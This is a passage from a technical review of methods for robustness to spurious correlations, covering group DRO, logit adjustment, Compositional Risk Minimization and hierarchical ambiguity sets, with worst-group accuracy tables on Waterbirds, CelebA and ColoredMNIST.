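| 2 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 91.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 98.1 |

A classifier that is right on every combination in its training data and wrong on all others would score exactly the share in the second column. ERM, group DRO and JTT all score close to that share, even though group DRO was given the true colour labels. A method cannot give blue cubes more weight if the training data contains none.

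The last column shows results for unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), the method of Tsirigotis and colleagues. It takes biased predictions from the same pretrained network and linear classifier that they use to form validation groups, and it initialises the main network with the pretrained network's weights. During training, uLA adds a term to the main network's logits for how likely each label is given the biased prediction, so the network has to learn what the bias doesn't explain. The term is removed at test time. In ablations, the gain on this task came from the pretraining. Accuracy was much higher still when the true colour labels replaced the biased predictions, so inferring the spurious attribute remained a problem.

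In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) removed one group at a time from the training and validation sets of standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, averaged over the four choices of removed group, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 87.3% to 42.3%, slightly below ERM's 43.0%. Their own method, CRM, fell only from 86.0% to 78.7%. On CelebA, group DRO fell from 91.0% to 67.8% and CRM from 89.0% to 81.8%.

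CRM assumes that the label and the attribute each contribute a separate term to the log-probability of an image, apart from a constant for each combination. The missing group then follows from the other three:

waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water

The network learns the separate terms by predicting bird and background together, and CRM then adjusts the network's outputs as if all four combinations were equally common. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this works for every combination these sums can produce, and that under their assumption no method can work for any others. If the training set had only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, no sum would produce either missing group. CRM also needs attribute labels, which adversarial assignment is meant to make unnecessary.

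### Changes inside a group

A group can be present in training and still look different at test time. Group DRO takes each group's own distribution as fixed, but 56 waterbirds on land may not represent all waterbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let each group's distribution shift as well. Their objective is

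min over θ of max over β of Σ over g of β(g) × average over group g of [max over z′ of loss(z′, y)]

where β(g) is the weight of group g and z′ is any feature vector within a distance ε/√n(g) of the example's own features. At each step, the algorithm moves an example's features a little in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the classifier as group DRO does. Small groups get more room to move. With the Waterbirds counts, the permitted distance is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. An adversary that only reweights examples can't produce such shifts, because the new feature vectors need not belong to any training picture.

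They changed the smallest group in three benchmarks and compared methods that use the known groups. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Same group at test time | Group DRO, original data | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical method, original data | Hierarchical method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Upright digits | Digits turned by 90° | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
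| Waterbirds | Waterfowl | Seabirds | 90.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | Blond men without glasses | Blond men with glasses | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

The Waterbirds scores rise under the shift because the dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. After Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, group DRO reached 94.1% on the original data, so the shift to seabirds did lower its accuracy. The correction alone raised its score by 3.5 points, about twice the gap between group DRO and ProME in the 2026 comparison.

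On CelebA, group DRO lost nearly 30 points even though it had the correct group for every training picture. If glasses counted as a third attribute, blond men with glasses would be another combination missing from the training set. The hierarchical method recovered 12 of the lost points but still scored 18 points lower than on the original data.
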